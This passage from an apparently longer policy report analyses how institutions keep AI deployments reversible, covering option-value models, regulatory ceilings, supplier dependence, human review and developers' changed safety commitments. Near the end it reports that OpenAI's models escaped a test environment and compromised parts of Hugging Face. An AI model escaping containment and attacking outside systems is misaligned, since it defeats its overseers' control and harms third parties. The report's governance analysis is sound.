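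A tax of 0.3 points per percentage point would make this unprofitable. But if encouraging results raise the supplier's confidence to just over 65 per cent, it will expand to every claim despite the tax. The public then loses 40 points on average and gets only 30 back in tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for cases like this, where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would want to stop. Their formula gives a ceiling of 25 per cent of claims and a fee of 5 points. With those, the public is at least 5 points better off on average, whatever the supplier learns.

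A flat tax works worst when a technology's disasters are rare and large, because each period without one makes the developer more confident. Slow value errors also produce quiet periods. In the model, the developer interprets these periods correctly, but a real supplier might treat two uneventful years as proof of safety, even though a harm that takes six years to surface would not be visible by then.

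The result depends on the strong assumptions that the developer always wants to go further than the regulator would and that the regulator cares about the worst case. The basic version also assumes that the regulator learns nothing as the technology develops. If the regulator does learn, the best ceiling changes with the regulator's own evidence. The agency would therefore raise its ceiling when the holdout's results are good, not merely because the supplier has become more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that a tax that rises steeply enough protects the public from the worst losses, so their argument is mainly against flat taxes.

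Their most important assumption here is that development is irreversible, as it is with knowledge that nobody can unlearn, such as how to build a bomb. But an agency that raises AI's share of claims from 60 to 70 per cent can lower it again if it still has the officers. The argument for a hard ceiling is therefore strongest for steps like closing the last office. It is weaker for expansions that the agency could reverse, especially since the public in the example would forgo 75 of the 100 points available under a strict ceiling if the AI turned out to be good.

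### Dependence across a whole sector

Each institution can stay within its limits while the sector depends heavily on one supplier. Suppose 20 benefits agencies cap any single supplier at 40 per cent of their claims, and all of them choose the same company for that 40 per cent. If its system proves biased, the other suppliers would have to expand by two-thirds to replace it. If the agencies had divided their claims equally among five suppliers, the remaining four would have to expand by only a quarter. The agencies' fallbacks could also fail together if all 20 plan to hire the same few hundred retired officers.

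In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, concluded that financial firms' growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Parliament responded with the critical third parties regime in 2023. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then demand information from the supplier, assess its resilience and make rules for it.

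The Treasury was slow to use its powers to designate critical third parties. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, complained that they were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The first designations took effect on 13 July. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, designated as cloud and technology suppliers. The list included no company that mainly develops AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and none appears to have been added since. The Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

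Designating a supplier as a critical third party does not limit how many banks may depend on it, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The regime is mainly meant to keep services running, so regulators might never notice a model that stayed available but gave slightly biased answers.

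The Financial Policy Committee has since become more worried about AI. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it warned that advanced AI was connecting financial institutions more closely through shared technologies and suppliers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it also considered what might happen when many firms' AI agents react to similar information. The trade body UK Finance says the Bank expects important suppliers to be resilient whether or not they are designated.

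The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is more concerned with cyberattacks. In an August letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial institutions to make sure that they could recover from disruption and that their critical suppliers were resilient (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE, Bailey argued in the letter that a breach at one shared supplier could compromise many firms.

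Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, an advisory group that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, came closest to discussing value errors. According to the June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they distinguished outages, which can spread within minutes, from correlated errors, which spread gradually and may become apparent only when someone compares firms. The 20 agencies could make such a comparison if some of them did not use the AI. It would work like a holdout, though less reliably, because the agencies also differ in other ways. If all 20 used the same system, comparing them would not reveal an error they shared.

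A sector-wide ceiling on any one model's share of the work needs an authority that knows every institution's suppliers. It could keep a register of who uses which model and refuse new contracts that would take a model above, say, a third of the sector's work. Institutions that applied late would resent having to buy a worse system, and weaker suppliers would face less competition. Spreading the work across suppliers would also achieve little if their models made the same error.

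### AI inside purchased software

An institution cannot limit AI it doesn't know it has. Shelby points out that AI often comes inside a supplier's product, or a team adds it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the AI register. Regulation Tomorrow reports that British financial firms surveyed in 2024 expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the risks that would grow most over the following three years. The ESRB (2026), the European Union's monitor of risks to the financial system, says firms need to know where AI operates, including in software connected to outside suppliers.

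AI that the agency doesn't know about could make its holdout less reliable. Suppose the company that scans its documents adds a feature that summarises medical reports, and the officers in the holdout start reading the summaries. The agency would still record their 10,000 claims a year as decisions made without AI. If the summaries leave out hints of an unassessed disability, the officers will close more claims too early, and the gap that should have revealed the main system's bias will shrink.

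Contracts can require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, including AI from their own suppliers, and to let the customer switch it off. They should also require notice of changes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among members of the Bank's advisory group about how little control firms have over updates, which often come at short notice. Disclosures will be incomplete, so the agency could also block its connections to outside AI services for an afternoon and see what stops working. This test would not reveal a model running inside the purchased software.

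### People who always approve

Limits that reserve decisions for people fail if those people approve whatever the AI recommends. In the 2024 survey, firms described only 2 per cent of their AI uses as fully autonomous, but the figure does not show how often people changed the outcome in the other uses. Members of the Bank's advisory group noted in June that human review is widely relied on but may not be practical everywhere.

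Workload alone can make approval meaningless. An officer who decides 500 claims a year spends nearly four hours on each. If 20 officers had to approve all 200,000 of the AI's drafts, each would see about 40 a day and have 11 minutes per draft.

Officers may overturn few drafts because the AI is usually right or because they are not checking carefully. To help tell which, the agency can have officers decide some claims before they see the draft. In the silent running before launch, officers and the AI disagreed on 4 per cent of claims. If officers who see the draft first overturn only 0.5 per cent, seven out of eight disagreements have disappeared. Some officers may have changed their minds for good reasons, so the agency should also include files with known errors in the drafts. A supervisor would have to stop any wrong decisions in this test before they reached claimants. If 200 drafts wrongly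 recommend closing a claim and officers catch only 30, their approval adds little protection.

Until its officers do well on such tests, the agency should count the AI drafts they approve towards the ceiling on AI's share. This would also remove the incentive to have a few people approve AI drafts just so that the results count as human judgement.

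## What reversibility costs and what it is worth

The agency would pay for its holdout, reserve officers and portable records every year, and might never need them. Whether they are worth the money depends on how likely the AI is to do serious harm, how soon anyone would notice, and how fast the agency would otherwise lose the ability to respond. Economists have studied such decisions for fifty years, starting with decisions about forests.

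### Option value

Option value is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning more. The idea comes from two 1974 papers. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered the development of wild land. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road that would run through public forests around Paris. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

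The benefits agency faces a similar choice over its last office that works without AI. Suppose closing the office saves £10 million in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that evidence of harm emerges before the second period, in which case the office would be worth £50 million. If the agency has to decide once and for all, closing is worth £20 million and keeping is worth £15 million on average, so it closes the office. But it could keep the office for one period and then decide. If harm emerges, it has an office worth £50 million, and if not, it closes the office and saves £10 million. On average this is worth

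0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = £22 million

The option value is the extra £2 million.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result, which rests on a simple inequality:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. Choosing between A and B after learning their values is at least as good, on average, as choosing the one with the better average beforehand. The value of being able to learn before committing is therefore never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher also shows that this value is equivalent to the value financial economists place on a company's right to postpone an investment.

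OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. If the agency will know no more in the second period than it does now, keeping the office is worth at most £15 million, and the agency should close the office at once. This makes reversibility less valuable against slow value errors, because the agency is least likely to learn about those in time.

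The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices like closing an office. Economists have disagreed about how far it extends to choices of degree, such as what share of claims to give to AI. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the result holds widely and that the two real exceptions are special cases, though Fisher was defending his own idea.

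### Four kinds of cost

The forest planner can develop or wait. The agency has another choice, which is to deploy the AI now and pay to keep a way back. Suppose an officer costs £50,000 a year, or £100 for each of 500 claims, and the AI costs £20 a claim. Handling all 200,000 claims with AI then saves £16 million a year. Staying reversible reduces that saving, and it also has costs that don't appear in the budget:

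| Cost | What causes it | Invented figures for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | Staged rollouts and pilots | £8 million for each year in which the AI handles only half the claims |
| Duplicate staff | Fallbacks, holdouts and ceilings | £4 million a year for 100 officers who decide a quarter of the claims |
| Weaker integration | Portable formats, and software that must also work without the AI | £0.8 million a year, if the agency loses 5 per cent of the savings |
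| Worse service for some people | Holdouts, ceilings and delay | 700 extra wrong decisions a year in a holdout of 10,000 claims, if officers err on 10 per cent and the AI on 3 per cent |

The £4 million is how much more the officers cost than the AI would for the same claims. During a rollout, the savings are delayed because some of those officers are kept on, so the agency should take care not to count the same money twice.

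The loss from weaker integration is the hardest to estimate because it grows over time. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* notes that firms typically reorganise some time after first adopting AI. An agency that refuses to reorganise around its AI may therefore lose little in the first year but a great deal by the tenth.

Some of this spending pays for itself even if the AI never does any harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait, while the technology keeps improving. A firm that runs a pilot gives up savings today to gain experience, and the pilot is better than waiting only if that experience is worth more than the pilot costs. A firm that deploys now captures only part of later improvements, but it captures more if its system is modular, so that it can replace parts separately.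 If a better model would save the agency another £10 million a year, and a modular design lets it capture 80 per cent of that instead of 30, the design is worth £5 million a year. Tewari works for an investment firm and offers a theoretical model with no data on real firms. The point about modular design is still a good argument for portability, though not for reserve officers.

The last row of the table is different in kind, because the cost falls on particular claimants instead of taxpayers.

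### A choice in two periods

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a small model of the value of reversibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In each of two periods, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from not at all to everywhere. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability µ the AI also does harm d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew of the harm would want to stop. If the AI is harmful, wider adoption makes the harm more likely to be noticed before the second period, with a 50 per cent chance at half adoption and certainty at full adoption. A discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes the second period count for less than the first.

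If the planner can reverse the decision, full adoption is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

The first two terms are the average result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which the planner collects only if the AI turned out to be harmless. If the planner can't reverse, the same gamble runs twice, and full adoption is worth

(1 + δ)(b − µd)

With b = 1, d = 3, µ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is worth 0.73 if it is reversible and 0.19 if it isn't. Reversibility is therefore worth 0.54, more than half of one period's benefit. A planner who can't reverse does best to adopt in about 59 per cent of uses, because that gives a fair chance of noticing the harm while leaving 41 per cent of uses free of it. Partial adoption at this share is worth 0.28.

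Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft need correcting. The draft gives the highest probability of harm at which reversible adoption is still worthwhile as (1 + δ)b/(d − δb), but its proof leads to a denominator of d + δb. With the numbers above, the printed formula puts that limit at 90 per cent and the corrected one at 49 per cent. The draft's formula for partial adoption gives 77 per cent instead of 59, but this error matters less because adopting 77 per cent is still worth 0.26.

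Even the corrected limit is surprisingly permissive. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below a third. At 40 per cent, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but the whole plan is worth 0.34 if the planner can reverse it. Gans concludes that people should often adopt AI faster when they learn about harm by using it and can stop.

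But the agency's AI could handle every claim for years without anyone noticing its bias. If full adoption has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the harm before the second period, the value of reversibility under full adoption falls from 0.54 to 0.054. Even a planner who can't reverse should then adopt fully, because holding back preserves a choice that the planner will rarely have the evidence to make. The case for caution is weaker even though the expected harm is greater, since the harm more often continues unnoticed. An agency that pays for the means of reversal but not for finding out whether it needs them is wasting most of its money.

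### Why the best adoption path may be slow

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give more cautious advice. Their paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back.

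In the simplest case, a sector should switch once

N − O > µλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (c − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, µ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses for ever, which is the old technology's output plus the damage (c times the new technology's output), minus what the new technology still produces. The growth rates g_O and g_N and the discount rate ρ convert these yearly amounts into present values.

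Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability starts at 20 per cent, and it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first and the most dangerous switch last. Working through the rule with their numbers gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

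| Year | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology starts to spread slightly earlier, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but then spreads much more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the slower spread. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage also grows faster when capability does. And when future benefits are growing quickly, missing a few early years makes little difference to the total.

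The size of the effect depends heavily on the gap between the growth rate and the 4 per cent discount rate. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows for ever at 2.6 per cent has a present value of 71. At 3.8 per cent growth, the present value is 500. Few people would trust a growth forecast that far ahead, so the sixty-year path is better as an illustration than as a timetable. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and sectors should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

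Acemoglu and Lensman's result about firms is more robust. A firm follows the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it bears, so it switches too early. In one example, a firm does damage worth four times its output but counts only half of that damage. With the slower-growing technology, 92 per cent of sectors would then have switched by year 30, compared with an optimal share of 29 per cent. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

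The agency, like a firm, will tend to value reversibility too little, because the £16 million saving appears in its own budget while the cost of evictions falls on claimants, landlords and local councils. Competition can strengthen this tendency in firms.

### Waiting or using

Gans and Acemoglu and Lensman disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how harm comes to light. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it takes time and doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, since people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans calls this "lab learning". He compared the best level of adoption in the first period with what a planner who could learn nothing would choose:

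| How people learn of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more | Adopt less if the AI looks worthwhile, and possibly more if it doesn't |
| By waiting | No change | Adopt less if the AI looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in an interview that the only way to address AI's risks properly was to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

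Guerreiro and colleagues' model suggests a compromise, because in it a small test can reveal a lot. In a simplified version, the chance of learning about the harm is xᵃ, where x is the share of people who use the AI and a is below 1. If a is 0.5, testing on 1 per cent of people gives a 10 per cent chance of learning. If a is 0.1, the chance is 63 per cent. In Gans's example with irreversible adoption, a test this informative, followed by full adoption if no harm appeared, would be worth about 0.43. The best plan under Gans's assumption, starting with 59 per cent, was worth only 0.28. The case for wide early use therefore depends on the assumption that information grows in proportion to use, which is often false.

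Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that regulators either permit a release or require a limited test, then use the test results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They say audiences used to find it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In their view, Anthropic did so in April 2026 when it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model.

Slow value errors become visible only after a system has been in use for some time. Nobody can discover in a laboratory that a claims system leads to evictions, but a small rollout can reveal as much as a wide one if the agency waits for the results. For this kind of harm, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth than Gans's, as long as people have a trial to learn from.

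Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning in a model where a side effect may become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, which caps how far a developer may expand in each period and which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Of the rules that protect this well, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Like their earlier ceiling, the speed limit matters less if the regulator can undo an expansion.

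Gans's practical advice is milder than his model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends an approach close to a staged rollout, with more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

### What it is worth to stop the decay

Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or not reversible at all, and Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance that adoption will be irreversible. Real institutions gradually lose the ability to reverse adoption as staff leave and records change format. The following formula, which is original to this report, illustrates that decline.

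Suppose an AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, but has a probability µ of a hidden fault that makes it do a net harm of D a year instead. If the fault exists, it comes to light at a yearly rate h, so the average detection lag is 1/h years. The agency loses its ability to reverse the deployment at a yearly rate k. The discount rate is r.

The chance that the fault comes to light around year t, while the agency can still act on it, is proportional to

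h × e^(−ht) × e^(−kt)

Stopping the AI then saves D a year for ever, which is worth D/r at that point. Discounting this back to the present, adding up over all years and multiplying by the chance that the fault exists gives

option value = (µD/r) × h/(h + k + r)

The fraction implies that the option is valuable if detection is fast compared with decay and discounting, and nearly worthless if the agency usually loses the ability to work without the AI before it learns that it should stop using it.

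Take µ = 0.1, D = 2, r = 0.05 and k = 0.2, so that the ability to reverse lasts five years on average. The table shows how much it would be worth to stop the decay altogether, first as a total and then as an equal payment every year:

| Average detection lag | Option value with decay | Option value without decay | Upkeep worth paying each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (h = 1) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3% of the AI's benefit |
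| 10 years (h = 0.1) | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 50 years (h = 0.02) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4% |

Maintaining the ability to reverse a deployment is worth most when harm takes a moderate time to appear, about nine years with these numbers. If harm appears within a year, the agency can usually still reverse the deployment without special effort. If it takes fifty years, the savings from stopping are too distant to count for much.

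The formula assumes constant rates, a single fault that is either present or absent, and harm that stays the same size. It also assumes that reversal is free, immediate and complete, and that the agency acts as soon as someone detects the fault. The Post Office did not, so for an institution like that h should be the rate at which somebody with authority admits the problem. In practice, detection also depends on decay, because faults take longer to detect when records are unreadable, so upkeep may be worth more than the table suggests.

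For the agency, 8 per cent of the benefit is about £1.2 million a year, enough to pay about 30 officers. That would cover the 20 in the holdout but not the 100 who could decide a quarter of the claims. The £4 million annual cost of 100 officers would be justified only if the probability of a serious fault were about 33 per cent instead of 10.

The holdout looks better because it has two benefits. If it cuts the average detection lag from six years to three, and its officers pass on enough skill to halve the rate of decay, these benefits are together worth about £0.9 million a year, slightly more than the holdout's £0.8 million cost.

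The answer depends heavily on D. If the AI closes 2,000 extra claims too early each year, a D of 2 implies that each closure does £24,000 of harm. If each did £10,000 of harm instead, the total would be £20 million, only £4 million more than the AI saves, and the upkeep worth paying would fall to about £150,000 a year. Below £8,000 per closure, the agency would do better to keep the biased AI than to return entirely to officers.

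But the agency doesn't have to return entirely. If officers took over only the closures, at a cost of £4 million a year, the agency would end £20 million of harm and keep most of its savings. The net gain from acting would be £16 million instead of £4 million, and the upkeep worth paying would quadruple to about £600,000. So a small reserve may be worth more than its size suggests if it can take over just the part of the work that causes harm.

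### If delay costs lives

The strongest practical objection concerns AI that saves lives. Suppose a hospital system is expected to save 100 lives a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a slow error makes it cause a net 200 deaths a year instead. Delaying it by a year would then lose an average of 85 lives. If researchers have a one in five chance of finding the error during that year, and hospitals would otherwise discover and stop it after six years, the delay would save an average of only 12 lives, so people who defend it as the safe choice are overlooking most of the deaths.

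If hospitals could never stop using the system and an error ran for 50 years, the same delay would instead be worth 100 lives. Most of the case for delay in this example comes from the risk of being unable to stop, and keeping a working fallback reduces that risk without making patients wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman's example shows the same effect for a whole economy. With the slower-growing technology, 29 per cent of sectors should have switched by year 30 if each has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck, and 73 per cent should have switched if the chance is 25 per cent. In this model, reversibility is a reason to adopt AI sooner, although people often describe it as slowing AI down.

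Spending on a fallback can still lead to deaths indirectly, because the money could have paid for nurses. This is a fair objection to a large reserve, and the hospital has to answer it with its own estimates of µ, D and the detection lag.

### If the option is kept out of habit

An institution can also keep paying for safeguards it should drop. Managers rarely want to be the ones who cut a safeguard, and the staff whose jobs depend on it will say it is essential.

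The option to reverse a deployment should lose value as reassuring evidence accumulates. If a fault takes ten years on average to show, ten years without any sign of one reduce its probability from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the upkeep worth paying for the fallback falls from 8 per cent of the AI's benefit to 3 per cent. The agency could therefore give the fallback's budget an expiry date, as it does the AI's permission.

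Years without reported harm are evidence of safety only if someone was checking for harm. An agency that has no holdout and doesn't check debt records has an h close to zero, so even ten such years are almost no evidence. Cutting the officers who check for harm because nobody has found any would be a mistake.

Tewari cites the management scholars Adner and Levinthal, who caution that a real option needs a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision later. Even a well-trained reserve of officers is not a real option if no minister would dare to use it.

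The agency might also do more good by spending the money on improving the AI. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans compares spreading research across rival technologies with concentrating it on the leading one. Spreading it makes switching easier if the leader proves harmful, but concentrating it may make the leader useful enough to keep despite the harm. Gans gives historical examples of how hard switching can be, such as petrol cars, whose pollution people understood for decades before electric cars became a serious alternative.

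For known faults, the agency should seriously consider fixing the AI instead of keeping 100 officers. If it has found that the AI neglects missing payslips, for example, the fix is probably cheaper. The argument is weaker for faults that nobody has found, because the supplier will improve what the agency measures, which is the number of days to a decision.

### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows the true values of µ, h or k for a new AI system. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their parameters are highly uncertain. They got their 20 per cent chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

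One response is to use rules that need fewer estimates, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's ceilings and speed limits, though the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful. The OECD chapter argues more modestly that waiting can still be worthwhile when the probabilities are unknown, if it helps reveal them.

Experience with other technologies can at least narrow the range. Downing and colleagues found that the new drugs they studied often received later warnings but were rarely withdrawn. If AI systems resembled drugs, the agency would be much more likely to need a targeted correction than to need to abandon AI altogether. The comparison is loose, since regulators test drugs far more thoroughly than anyone tests claims software.

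The agency can also calculate how likely a serious fault would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. For the 100 officers, that threshold was 33 per cent. Without a better estimate, a minister could reject that proposal if they think the true figure is somewhere between 5 and 15 per cent, or accept it if they think the figure is above 40.

Where the agency does need a better estimate, the cost of the harm may matter more than its probability or the detection lag. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation, but ordinary questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more. In the agency's case, changing the detection lag from 50 years to ten roughly doubles the upkeep worth paying, while changing the cost of a premature closure from £10,000 to £24,000 multiplies it by eight. Its officers already close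 6 per cent of claims too early, so the agency could narrow that cost range before launching the AI by finding out what happened to a few hundred of those claimants.

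## Whether competition erodes these practices

A company may decide that a safeguard is worth its cost and still drop it, because a rival without the safeguard can charge less. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much of the resulting harm the company would bear, and on whether anyone can make its competitors pay for the same safeguard.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two companies process insurance claims with AI, and each earns 10 a year. Keeping the AI reversible, with reserve staff and portable records, costs 1. A company that drops these practices while the other keeps them can cut its prices and take 3 of the other's earnings. It also risks an error that it can't undo, and the resulting lawsuits and lost customers cost it 3 on average. The table gives the first company's earnings, then the second's:

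| | Second company keeps the practices | Second company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps the practices | 9 and 9 | 6 and 10 |
| First company drops them | 10 and 6 | 7 and 7 |

Each company earns 1 more by dropping the practices, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 9 each by keeping them. With a penalty of 2 for dropping the practices, a company that drops them earns 8 instead of 9 if its rival keeps them, and 5 instead of 6 if its rival drops them too, so each company does better by keeping them.

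Call the cost of the practices c, the earnings a company can take from its rival s, and its own expected loss from dropping the practices e. Dropping them pays if e is less than c + s, but both companies would be better off keeping them if e is more than c. The trap therefore exists when

c < e < c + s

which here means an expected loss between 1 and 4. Above 4, each company keeps the practices out of self-interest. Below 1, the companies have no reason of their own to cooperate. If most of the harm falls on claimants and e is only 0.5, both companies earn 9.5 without the practices and 9 with them. Their trade association would have no reason to write a common standard, and only outside rules would help. The penalty has to exceed c + s − e, which is 1 in the original example and 3.5 in this one.

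Slow value errors tend to lower e. Suppose the loss of 3 arrives six years later, there is an even chance that nobody traces the harm to the company, and the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. The expected loss is then worth 0.85 today, less than the practices cost. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early for a related reason: they count only the damage they bear themselves.

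Real competitors face each other year after year, which gives them more reason to cooperate. Suppose each company keeps the practices until it sees the other drop them, then drops them for good. A company that drops them first gains 1 unit a year until its rival notices, and loses 2 units a year afterwards. If companies value each year at 90 per cent of the one before, cooperation can survive even when the rival takes ten years to notice. But if there is also an even chance each year that the competition ends for good, the rival has to notice within a year for cooperation to survive. AI developers who expect somebody to win a decisive lead soon are closer to the second case. Dismissing reserve staff is also much harder for a rival to see than cutting prices.

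### Anthropic's and OpenAI's changed commitments

Anthropic has described its own position in similar terms. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops that unconditional promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

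Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons besides competition: a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that no company could achieve alone, and tests that gave no clear answer. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer waiting for such evidence therefore has a weak case for asking its rivals to wait too.

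Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise covers the hard case, a close race against at least one careless rival. Such races may be common. If there were five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 33 per cent.

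In the policy, Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up its commitment because it expected competitive pressure, before it had lost anything by pausing. The change may also have made other companies' promises less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

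OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. AiNews called this a "competitive response clause" and worried that safety standards would come to depend on what other companies chose to do. The conditions are stricter than that name suggests, though the last one is easy to meet if the rival is careless. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard in response.

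Neither company's document covers slow value errors in much detail. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. Twelve thousand people losing benefits over six years would not qualify. The two cases are good evidence of how companies treat burdensome promises under competition, but only indirect evidence about fallbacks or portability.

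### The EU's postponement

Governments also compete, mainly for investment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which became law in July 2026, postponed the European Union's high-risk AI duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, nine days before the duties would have begun to apply.

The official reasons were partly practical. Besides the missing technical standards, the European Commission reported that countries were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. It warned that these delays could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. But when the Council of the EU announced the final vote in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

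It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to competition. Enforcing duties before anyone had defined how to meet them would have caused considerable confusion, and legislators did set fixed dates. They also gave national authorities another year, until August 2027, to set up their regulatory sandboxes, so one official route to a careful rollout will be late too. The delay harms reversibility less than it appears to, because the postponed articles require a way to stop the AI but do not require keeping staff who could take over its work.

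### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In February 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. But OpenAI slowed down that summer. In July its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August the company concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

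OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and required closer monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of this monitoring directly to customers.

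OpenAI's main rivals did not join its pause. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger lay in concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

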